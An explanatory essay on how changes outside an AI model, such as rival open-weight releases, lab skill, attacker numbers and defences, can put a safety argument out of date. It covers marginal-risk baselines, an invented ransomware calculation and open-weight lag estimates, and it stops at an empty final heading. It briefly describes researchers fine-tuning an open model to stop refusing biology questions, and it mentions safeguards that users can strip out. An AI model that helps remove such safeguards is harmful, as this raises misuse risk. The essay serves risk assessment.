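# How changes outside an AI model can put its safety argument out of date

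## What a safety argument assumes about the world

Before a company releases a new AI model, it usually has to persuade its board, a regulator or the public that the release is safe enough. The reasons it gives make up a safety argument. Some of them describe the model, and the evidence for those comes from testing it. Others describe the world the model will enter, which keeps changing after the release.

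A developer might argue that it can release a model that is good at biology because the model adds little to what anyone can already find on the internet. The developer might also say that few people could do the laboratory work that turns such information into a biological weapon, and that if somebody tried anyway, the firms that make DNA to order would notice a dangerous request or health authorities would spot the outbreak early.

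All of these reasons depend on the world outside the model. The remark about laboratory work concerns people, training and equipment, and the remark about defences concerns DNA firms and health authorities. "Adds little" compares the model with the internet. Even if the developer never altered a parameter after finishing the argument, every one of its reasons could be false three years later. The model could also become safer than the argument claims, for example if DNA firms that used to fill orders without checking them began to check them all.

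The reasons also depend on each other. How much it matters that information is already public depends on what the would-be attacker lacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, says that AI systems can lower the barrier of expertise by combining and interpreting what is already on the internet and fitting the advice to a particular purpose, in a passage quoted in ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*. A model that holds no secret facts may therefore still help someone who lacks skill. To show that a model adds little to what the internet offers, a comparison has to cover explanation and troubleshooting as well as facts.

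### The safety case and what ties it together

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and carmakers, hospitals and the people responsible for high-rise buildings have since adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed using them for the most capable general-purpose models. It says safety cases spread because older safety regimes asked companies to follow design rules, and a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following rules made anyone look at the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, the system counts as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

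In a safety case, the claim is what the developer wants to establish. Buhl and colleagues give the example that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. The argument is a set of smaller claims that, if true, together imply the main claim. Evidence for the smaller claims includes test results, reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave, and the judgement of consulted experts. Buhl and colleagues describe the assumptions as "conditions under which the safety case holds".

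A safety argument relies on assumptions to apply evidence gathered at one time and place to the time and place where its claim has to hold. Suppose the developer in the opening example backs its point about laboratory work with a history of past attempts, most of which failed in the lab. That history supports a claim about next year only if lab work is still about as hard then. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses as its starting point, requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given environment". AISI also expects evidence about the deployment context alongside the technical evidence.

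In practice, a safety argument's assumptions about the outside world are often hard to find. The sample assumptions that Buhl and colleagues offer concern improvements to the system itself. Their hypothetical developer allows for a year of progress in prompting and scaffolding (software that people build around a model to help it with tasks), plus a certain amount of further training, and promises a new safety case once the system has outgrown those allowances. That is a good assumption because it includes the condition under which it expires. But the sample doesn't mention rival models, laboratory skill, attackers or public defences. Those facts enter through the "red lines", the levels of ability below which the developer treats the model as harmless. To draw such a line, the developer must assume something about the people who might misuse the model, because a degree of help that is harmless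 while laboratory work is hard may not be harmless once it is easy. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of current practice in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, where they argue that companies use capability thresholds as a substitute for risk and that these thresholds often leave out external factors such as the threat landscape.

Writing the whole argument down lets people see what happens to the conclusion when a piece of evidence changes. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a safeguard (a measure that makes misuse or theft of the model harder) that stops working. This benefit lasts only as long as somebody keeps reading the document. Feakins and colleagues stress that in older industries a safety case follows the system from the start of development to its retirement, and they criticise much of the AI work for producing a justification at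 the moment of deployment. They worry about "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already taken. Their main concern is the neglected stages before release, but a company that kept its safety case up to date could also record changes in the outside world, for instance in a maintained list of assumptions, or assumption register. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, though practitioners mostly think that they work.

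A safety case can fail because people learn something new about the model or because the world changes. If a better test reveals that the model could always have coached a beginner through a dangerous procedure, the argument was already wrong when the developer signed it. Suppose instead that a company starts selling a machine that carries out the procedure unaided. The argument was right when the developer signed it and became wrong later, though neither the model nor what people know about it changed. Outside change refers only to this second kind of case. Better scaffolding is a borderline case. The software comes from outside, but it changes what the model can do, so it belongs with the facts about the model, and the right response is to test the model again.

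### The world with the model and the world without it

To say how much an outside change matters, one needs a few terms, which writers on AI risk do not all use alike.

A threat model describes who might cause harm with a system, by what route, and what stands in the way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) contains several short ones, each with an actor, a target and a means of attack. In one, a moderately able criminal group attacks a small business with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Nearly everything in that description is a fact about the world, such as how able these groups are, how well small firms look after their systems, and whether victims tend to pay.

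Absolute risk is the total risk with the model in the world. Older industries tend to set their limits this way. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in a chosen comparison world, called the baseline. In a made-up example, if the yearly chance of some attack is 2 in 1,000 without the model and 3 in 1,000 with it, the absolute risk is 3 in 1,000 and the marginal risk is 1 in 1,000.

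Criminals attacked computers long before language models existed, so it would be odd to blame a new model for all cyberattacks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends using marginal risk, the increase in risk due to AI, wherever AI worsens an existing danger. It recommends expressing that increase as an amount of harm rather than a percentage, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks. For a harm that only AI could cause, such as a model escaping human control, there is no earlier risk to subtract, so marginal risk equals total risk. Marginal risk is also generally easier to measure, according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*.

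The difficulty in assessing marginal risk is choosing what to compare the model with. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses as its baseline a world in which nobody uses language models, estimated from historical rates, incident reports and case studies, with experts checking the results. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead defines marginal risk as the increase beyond what "existing models or other technologies" already pose. A new model that closely resembles six others could therefore have a large marginal risk under the first definition and almost none under the second. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls these the pre-AI and post-AI baselines. Neither definition is wrong, but readers learn very little from the phrase "low marginal risk" unless they know which baseline it uses.

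Uplift is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. To measure it, researchers give some participants the model and others a baseline set of tools, typically the internet without AI, and compare how well each group does. The result depends on both the model and the tools the comparison group had that year. Risk depends on uplift and also on conditions outside the laboratory, namely how many people attempt the task, how far they would get without the model, and how often someone stops them.

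An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw the model if a change in the world makes its safety argument out of date. A company that has published the weights can't do either for the copies people have downloaded, so its assumptions about the world need to stay true for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

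### Four kinds of outside assumption

A safety argument's assumptions about the world fall into four kinds: which other models are available, what practical barriers stand between knowledge and harm, who the attackers are, and how good the defences are. The opening argument stated all of these except the one about attackers, but it depended on that one too, because "few people could do the laboratory work" is reassuring only if those few don't want to cause harm.

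Other available models matter because an attacker can choose among them. Risk rises when a developer publishes an open-weight model with strong biological knowledge and safeguards that users can strip out. It falls when a company that had been running a permissive model tightens its filters or shuts the model down. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put leading open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones in general ability, though the gap may be wider or narrower in biology. A developer whose argument assumes that nobody else has a certain capability should probably not count on that for long. When a laxer rival disappears, total risk falls, but the marginal risk of the remaining models rises if it is measured against their rivals.

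Practical barriers make harm difficult even for someone who knows what to do. The best-known in biology is the wet-lab bottleneck, the assumption that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, not of information, stops most would-be makers of biological weapons. A firm weakens this barrier if it automates a technique that used to take years of practice and sells it as a service. The barrier can also grow, because people learn some techniques only by working beside an expert. If the last experts retire without training anyone, written instructions may not be enough to bring the skill back.

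A safety argument depends on how many attackers there are, what they want, what they can afford, and what is for sale to them. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release, mentions underground marketplaces that now sell ready-made AI tools, which lower the skill an attack requires. A developer whose threat model assumed unskilled attackers would have to revise that assumption, even if its own AI model had no part in those tools. The threat can also shrink for more ordinary reasons, for example if police arrest the members of a capable group or the members find that simple fraud pays better.

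Defences include everything that stops an attack or limits the damage. For biology, Bengio and colleagues list checks on DNA orders and the customers who place them, networks for detecting outbreaks early, and stockpiles of vaccines and other medical supplies. Risk rises if a government stops paying for an outbreak-detection network, and falls when defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. For example, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown software flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. But a tool that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and Bengio and colleagues warn that such work sometimes shifts the balance between the two unpredictably. They also report that there is little concrete evidence of how well such defences work against AI-enabled harm. These defences may therefore be a weak reason to consider a model safe,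 even on the day of its release.

### Shifting baselines

The phrase "shifting baseline" comes from fisheries science. In a 1995 essay in *Trends in Ecology and Evolution*, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly wrote that each generation of his colleagues takes as normal the stocks it finds at the start of its career and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts with fewer fish and does the same, so each sees only a modest part of the total decline. The same pattern appears among fishers. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs, and few of the young ones realised that the large species had ever been common.

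The moving baseline is the part that carries over to AI. If every developer compares its new model with the models already on the market, each release can seem to add little risk, and no single comparison shows how much risk has accumulated. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk rises undetected across the industry.

The analogy fits less well in other ways. Pauly's scientists moved their baseline without knowing it, because none of them remembered the older sea. An AI developer chooses its baseline deliberately, and the people who worked in the field in 2023 are still working, so a comparison with that year can still be attempted. A newer baseline isn't always a mistake, either. If ten equally capable models are already free to download, withholding an eleventh protects few people, and a developer asking what its own decision will change has to count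 those ten. But the developer would be wrong to present the answer as a measure of how much risk there now is.

Pauly's story also describes only decline, with the sea getting emptier each time, but the facts behind an AI safety argument can improve. If DNA firms have begun to check orders that they used to fill unchecked, an earlier estimate of the danger is too high, and a developer that never revisits it will keep restrictions that are no longer needed.

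## How a risk estimate changes when the model does not

Most estimates of how much harm people might do with an AI model come from a multiplication:

expected harm per year = number of attempts per year × chance of passing each step × harm per success

An attack usually has several steps, and the attacker must pass all of them to succeed, so the formula multiplies the chances of passing each one.

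Nearly everything in this formula describes the world outside the AI model. The number of attempts depends on the attackers, the harm per success depends on their victims, and the chance of passing each step depends on the attackers' skill and the defences they meet. The model has no factor of its own, but it can change the others, for example by making one step easier or persuading more people to try.

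Suppose a model multiplies the chance of passing one step by u and changes nothing else. If N is the number of attempts, P is the product of all the chances without the model, and H is the harm per success, then

marginal risk = N × P × H × (u − 1)

A test of the model can supply u. The other three numbers have to come from studying criminals, victims and defences, and all three can change after the test.

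### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose criminals make 100 ransomware attempts a year against small firms. In each attempt they have to break into the firm's network (chance 0.2), take control of its main computers (0.5), reach its backups (0.05) and lock its files before anybody notices (0.5). These chances multiply to 0.0025, so the criminals succeed 0.25 times a year, or once every four years, on average. The harm per success stays the same throughout the example, so the number of successes can stand in for the total harm.

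A developer now releases a model that doubles the chance of breaking in, from 0.2 to 0.4. The expected number of successes rises to 0.5 a year, and the model accounts for 0.25 of them. The developer considers this risk acceptable.

A year later, a company that makes backup software changes its default settings, and the chance of reaching a firm's backups rises from 0.05 to 0.2. The AI model has not changed, but there are now 2.0 successes a year with it and 1.0 without it. Marginal risk has risen fourfold, from 0.25 to 1.0, because the model's help with breaking in leads to more successful attacks when backups stop fewer of them.

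Then another developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model. Criminals could now do just as well without the first model, so its marginal risk falls to 0, although there are still 2.0 successes a year. Measured against a pre-AI baseline, its marginal risk would still be 1.0. Finally, small firms buy better monitoring, which halves the chance that criminals lock the files unnoticed, and successes fall to 1.0 a year.

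| What has happened | Break in | Take control | Reach backups | Lock files | Successes a year with the model | Successes a year without it | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer releases the model | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Backups become easier to reach | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Equal open-weight model appears | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
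| Firms notice attacks sooner | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The biggest change came from the step with the smallest chance of success. A chance can't go above 1, so a chance of 0.5 can at most double, while a chance of 0.05 could rise twentyfold. It may not rise that far, since a step can be hard for reasons that last. But safety arguments tend to rely on the hardest step, as when a developer says that laboratory work stops nearly everyone. An error of a given size also matters most at that step. If the true chance of reaching the backups had been 0.10 instead of 0.05, the estimate would have doubled, whereas the same error of 0.05 in a chance of 0.5 would have changed it by a tenth.

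The example also assumed that every criminal who wanted to use the first model could already do so. Suppose instead that the model's filters had kept some of them out, and that the open-weight model led to another 50 attempts a year. Successes would then rise from 2.0 to 3.0 while the first model's marginal risk fell from 1.0 to 0. A developer who published only the marginal figure would report an improvement even though successful attacks had risen by half.

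### Steps that depend on the same skill

Multiplying the average chances of passing each step understates the risk if the same people tend to pass every step. If an attack has two steps, and one attacker in ten is an expert who always passes both while the other nine always fail both, the average chance at each step is 0.1. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.01, but one attacker in ten succeeds, so the true risk is ten times higher. The calculation should instead multiply the chance of passing the first step by the chance that people who passed it also pass the second. Here the second chance is 1, and 0.1 × 1 gives the correct risk of 0.1.

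Assuming that routes are independent can also overstate the risk when attackers have a choice of routes. If two independent routes each have a 0.5 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 0.75. If the same security team guards both, and on any given day stops either both or neither, the chance is only 0.5.

Changes in the outside world often affect several factors together. A tool that does the work of an expert could make three steps easier at once, and if it raised the chance of success at each step by half, the number of successes would more than triple. More people would probably try as well. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that its calculation leaves out this link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. The worked example also leaves it out, although easier backups would probably have attracted more than 100 attempts.

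### How published models make the estimate

A team led by the organisation SaferAI wrote both that methodology and its companion on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They use the formula above but split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year, because AI might draw in new criminals or speed up the existing ones.

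For the cyber study, the team first chose nine scenarios from the 560 combinations of attacker, target and method that the methodology's categories allow. The scenarios range from an amateur diverting invoice payments to a state agency stealing weapons designs. The team then used MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts attackers' activities into 14 kinds, to list the steps each attack requires.

The team then estimated a baseline without AI. For ransomware attacks on small firms, they needed the number of criminal groups that carry out one particular version of the attack. They started from roughly 700 "affiliates", criminals who use other people's ransomware in return for a share of the proceeds. They assumed that 200 of these were groups of about ten people, and that 80 of the 200 targeted firms of the right size. They also assumed that 40% of the 80 both stole and locked their victims' files,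 and that 29% of those got in through flaws in internet-facing software. That left about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

They put the number of attempts at 200 per group per year, again with a wide range (75 to 500). This was a compromise between 150, based on how much work they thought ten people could manage, and 350 and 400, based on past successes and the income a group would need. With a success rate of about 10%, the central figures multiply to roughly 200 successful attacks a year. Every input to this estimate is an assumption about something outside the model, and several are guesses.

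The team tested whether a reviewer would notice bad figures. They gave a cybersecurity expert a scenario with twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified and supported with false reasons, and he objected to all three. The test was fairly easy, though, because he knew that some figures might be false. He also called the two inflated figures only "a little high", although the team had raised one from 50% to 85%.

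To estimate what AI adds, the team used two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. They asked experts how likely an attacker would be to pass a given step, having passed the one before, with an AI that could reliably solve a particular task from these tests but none harder. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for the ransomware scenario, discussed their answers and then answered again. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible ones.

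All the experts gave ranges as well as best guesses. The team connected the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain quantities depend on others. A computer then drew a value for each factor from one expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times with different experts. This produced a spread of possible yearly damage in dollars.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher when attackers had the best AI of October 2025 than when they had none. The largest proportional rise was in the amateur's invoice fraud. The estimates were much higher still with an AI that could solve every task in both tests. No single factor drove the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor.

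For state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, the estimates fell below the baseline. The simulated experts often argued that the AI of the time would hinder a skilled attacker. They also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline's, which removed the high values that raise an average. The team thinks both effects contributed, so the fall is partly due to the method.

Human and simulated experts both estimated the risk from ransomware attacks on small firms. For the chances of passing steps, the simulated experts' estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, they were up to 70% lower. Together, these differences made the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk more than ten times as large in places. The two groups therefore disagreed most about the factors that describe the outside world.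 These factors have no upper limit of 1, so estimates of them can differ more widely. The team concludes that the totals for the other eight scenarios may be too low.

In all of these calculations, the team varied the AI and kept everything else as it was in the baseline. They left out any response by defenders because they thought attackers would probably adopt AI faster, and they assumed that attackers get full use of the AI despite its safeguards. They say that defenders' responses and the effect of safeguards could both be added. But estimating the effect of a change in the world would take more than editing one number. The experts saw the baseline figures when they estimated what attackers with AI could do, so if the baseline changes, somebody has to ask them for new estimates.

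### Which inputs go out of date first

The dollar amounts in a risk estimate probably go out of date fastest. The cyber study cites figures for LockBit, once the most active ransomware operation, that work out to about $53,000 per attack in the United States between 2020 and May 2023. Police disrupted LockBit in February 2024, and its affiliates' average takings were about $30,000 that year and about $5,000 in 2025. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different sources, but an estimate of LockBit's harm that still used $53,000 would be about ten times too high.

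The number of attackers also changes quickly. The same study cites a rise in active ransomware groups from 68 in 2023 to 95 in 2024, the year of the LockBit operation. The team based its figure of 700 affiliates partly on LockBit's peak size, so that figure may already have been out of date when they used it.

The chance of passing a step can change when attackers or defenders react to each other. According to the security firm Secureworks, whose figures the study cites, ransomware attackers spent an average of 4.5 days inside a victim's network in 2022 and less than 24 hours in 2023, probably because defenders had become better at spotting them. An estimate of how often firms catch an intruder within two days would have meant something different a year later, because the average attacker then stayed for less than one day.

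I would expect the list of steps to last longer than the numbers attached to them, but it can change as well.

The ransomware group Cl0p was known for both locking and stealing its victims' files, but now it increasingly just steals them. Skipping the locking removes a step at which an attack could fail. In the worked example, removing a step with a 0.5 chance of success would double the number of successful attacks, although each might do less harm because the victim could keep working.

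Outside facts also include which AI systems attackers can get, and the SaferAI method handles these fairly well. In May 2024 GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks, and in 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55% on most of the same set. The experts gave estimates for several levels of ability, so anyone can look up the estimate for a new score without asking them again. This stops working once AI systems solve every task, because stronger systems can no longer score higher.

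The no-AI baseline is difficult to update. The team built it from data that mostly predate the widespread use of AI by criminals. Newer data would describe present-day criminals better, but some of those criminals use AI. To remove AI's effect from the newer data, the team would need to know the size of that effect, which is what they are trying to estimate. They could keep the old baseline and let it become outdated, or update it and let it include some of AI's effect.

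### Whether the numbers are firm enough to use

The main objection to such estimates, raised in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, is that they are still too unreliable to base decisions on. The paper recommends that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are easier to check, and treat risk estimates as one input to their decisions. It adds that a company with a risk limit to meet has a reason to produce low estimates. Ziosi and colleagues find little stable scientific consensus in the field as a whole, because the technology changes so fast.

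The SaferAI papers give some evidence for the objection. Many of their explanations for the baseline probabilities end with a warning that the source material is weak. One of the nine experts was supposed to start from the baseline but gave an estimate three times lower, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

The team largely accepts this. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism. They defend publishing numbers because experts can then see exactly where they disagree, and because a number can turn out to be wrong. A forecast that AI will increase damage "significantly" fits almost any outcome. If the forecast is a tenfold increase and yearly damage barely changes, somebody has to recheck the inputs. They also point out that the nuclear and aviation industries refined their methods over decades.

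The point about disagreement is convincing, and the humans' and simulated experts' differing views on the number of attackers illustrate it well. The point about checking is weaker because, as the team acknowledges, AI systems and criminal behaviour are both changing. A rise in attacks is therefore hard to attribute to AI, and a year without a rise might mean only that defences improved as fast as attacks did. The team would like to address this by publishing predictions before controlled experiments in which only some participants have AI. Such experiments could test the estimates of what AI adds, but they wouldn't show how many criminals there are.

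A developer can work out the factor by which a change in the world raises or lowers the risk without a good estimate of the original risk, provided the change affects only one step and not the number of attempts. If an attempt to reach the backups becomes four times as likely to succeed and nothing else changes, the expected harm becomes four times as large, whatever the other factors are.

Capability thresholds also require risk estimates, because somebody has to decide how much ability is too much. Suppose the developer in the worked example accepts a marginal risk of up to 0.25 successes a year. At first, a model can double the chance of breaking in, from 0.2 to 0.4, and stay within that limit. Once the backups are easier to reach, a model that raises the chance only to 0.25 reaches the limit. If the developer kept the old threshold, it would approve a model that adds four times the risk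 it had meant to accept.

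## Measuring a model against what is already available

In the worked example, the first model's marginal risk fell from 1.0 to 0 when another developer released an equivalent model, even though criminals succeeded just as often as before. The fall came entirely from a change in the comparison world. Developers can choose from at least five such worlds, and their choice can determine whether a model looks harmless or dangerous.

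### Five baselines

The simplest baseline is a world without AI. The SaferAI team used it for its cyber estimates, and most uplift experiments approximate it by giving the comparison group internet access but no AI. Keeping AI out of the comparison group is harder now that many search engines show AI-generated answers above the links.

A developer can also compare its model with human experts. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* does this for chemistry and biology. Models first matched AISI's PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in 2024, and by the time of the report they scored up to 60% higher. Once every new model beats the experts, the comparison no longer distinguishes more dangerous models from less dangerous ones.

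The third option is to use the state of the world in some past year as the baseline, for example with only the models of 2023. This baseline does not change, so comparing against it can show how much risk has built up since. However, it requires knowing what people could do with the tools of that year, which gets harder to establish over time.

Another possible baseline is the developer's previous model. It suits a company that has changed little and wants to know whether its previous assessment still covers the new version. GovAI cites AISI's 2024 testing of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an example. However, any mistake in the previous assessment carries over to the new one.

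The last baseline is the riskiest model that people can already get. It is the most direct baseline for judging what difference a release will make, and it also changes the fastest.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, built versions that no longer refused dangerous requests and had extra training in biology. In one test, a set of long written questions about biological threats, the modified model beat human experts, who score about 20%. It did about as well as three open-weight models from other companies, and worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

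If a company had a rule against releasing any model that beats the baseline on that test, it could not release gpt-oss-120b with human experts as the baseline, but it could with o3 or the other open-weight models. The study didn't include the tools of 2023, but the model would probably beat those too, so the rule would block its release. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines scores from many tests into one index of general ability, gives gpt-oss-120b 140.8 points, compared with 126.0 for the GPT-4 of March 2023.

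The result also depends on the choice of test. When the task was to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, the modified model still scored far below the experts, so it would have passed even when compared with the human baseline.

### How marginal risk entered the debate

Marginal comparisons are older than AI. A principle in European transport regulation holds that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art, and GovAI notes that the nuclear industry also uses marginal risk. In these industries, the existing system usually sets the minimum safety level for a new one. GovAI finds it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

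In AI, the idea of marginal risk gained ground in the 2024 debate over whether developers should publish their models' weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed asking how much an open model adds to what closed models and web search already make possible, and they found that existing research mostly couldn't answer the question. A few months later, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cited them when it recommended using marginal risk for dangers that AI worsens but doesn't create. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* adopted the term, and several developers have since added comparisons with rivals to their safety frameworks.

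The meaning of the baseline seems to have changed. Counting closed models as part of what already exists makes sense when someone is deciding whether to release a model's weights. But the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* counts existing models in its general definition, so the same reasoning now covers every new model, including one at the frontier.

Some people reject the idea of marginal risk. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* calls it an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It gives the example of a virus laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. A second, equally careless laboratory would not make the first more acceptable. If their accidents are independent, the monthly chance of at least one pandemic rises to almost 2%.

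That is a good objection where each model is a separate source of harm, as with accidents, but it is weaker for misuse. A criminal who already has one capable model gains little from a second that can do the same things, so the two models' risks don't simply add up. A developer who says "others already offer this" therefore needs to show that attackers would use its model in place of the others.

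### When every step looks small

Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies for their 2025 paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* and found that the policies were inconsistent about whether the baseline was pre-AI, such as the technology of 2023, or post-AI.

Their main worry is that a move towards post-AI baselines would let risk build up unnoticed. Suppose every new open-weight model raises an attacker's chance of success by 5% over the best model before it, and every developer allows increases of up to 5%. After fifteen releases the chance has doubled, though no developer has broken its rule. A comparison with the world before the first release would have shown the whole increase.

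Alaga and Chen present this as a danger but don't claim it has already happened. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, say more about the factors behind their risk estimates, and prepare to bring total risk down by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The last recommendation is the hardest to follow because a developer controls only its own models, and much of the total risk comes from other developers' models.

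*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that it is unclear whether a company should count its own earlier models in the baseline or only its competitors', and whether it should count models that competitors are expected to release. If companies count expected models, each could behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

Open weights make this worse because a published model stays in the baseline permanently. A company that releases one open-weight model a year and compares each with the last raises its own baseline each time. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a "slippery slope" and bad risk management. Wallace and colleagues, who themselves relied on a comparison with existing open models, also warn that a series of open releases could bring the field to a dangerous level without any one of them standing out.

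### How far open-weight models trail

A post-AI baseline hides more when the available models improve faster, and open-weight models are improving quickly. On Epoch's index, the May 2025 version of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 142.2. In April 2026, Kimi K2.6, from another Chinese company, Moonshot, scored 151.6, a little above the 150.0 scored by GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025.

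Epoch estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model of the time was not clearly ahead of it. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

The four-month figure depends on what "clearly ahead" means. Epoch uses a generous standard, counting an open model as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the index. If the open model needed a higher estimated score than the closed one, the average gap would be six months. Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and leading closed developers don't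 always release their best models.

The forum post *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives this some support. It covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On a public software test, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.0. On a software test that CAISI had kept private, the scores were 41.7 and 78.0. The tests also differ in other ways, so secrecy may not fully explain the wider gap on the private test.

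For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, shorter than the 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. It also had the models carry out long attacks on simulated company networks on their own. The attack on one network involved 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

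On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the long attacks, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI trusts the short-task results more, because it tested the long attacks on only a few networks, none with active defenders. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

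Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, has an October 2026 entry that puts the cyber lag of open-weight models at 6 to 7 months, a little higher than AISI's earlier estimate. By then the leading open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The two figures don't show that the gap is widening, because Epoch used its own cyber index and AISI used its own tasks. The gap could still be widening, though. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

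| Estimate | What it covers | Lag | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Mostly public tests |
| AISI, December 2025 | General ability | 4 to 8 months | Relies on external data |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by a stricter rule) | Mostly public tests |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | One open model |
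| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months | One open model |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months | Few simulated networks, no active defenders |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months | Rests on one leading open model |

If a developer's safety argument assumes that its model is the only one with a certain hacking skill, that assumption may hold for about half a year. AISI sees the same period as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed systems before attackers get similar ones without safeguards.

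### Why biology may be different

None of the measured lags is specific to biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. There are reasons to expect the lag in biology to be either longer or shorter.

A developer can filter dangerous biology out of a model's training data. If open-weight developers do this well, their models could trail by much more in biology than they do overall. The evidence that filtering works is mixed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks. But OpenAI cut some of gpt-oss's biology data by about half, and the model still did as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without the cut. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on the details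 of the filtering, and developers publish too little about those details for anyone to check.

How readily a model answers sensitive questions also matters. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. An open model that has less knowledge than a closed one might still give a would-be attacker more help. But CAISI's test recorded only whether the models answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

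One biological comparison allows a rough estimate of the lag. On tests by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the modified gpt-oss-120b did about as well as o3, which was less than four months older. On Epoch's general index, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b is just below o3-mini, from January 2025, which suggests a lag of about six months. The lag in biology may therefore have been shorter than the general one. This is weak evidence, because the modified model's extra training explains part of the difference and index scores are uncertain by several points. Written tests also leave out hands-on skill, which researchers have had to study separately in a laboratory trial with novices.

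### The worst case for an open-weight model

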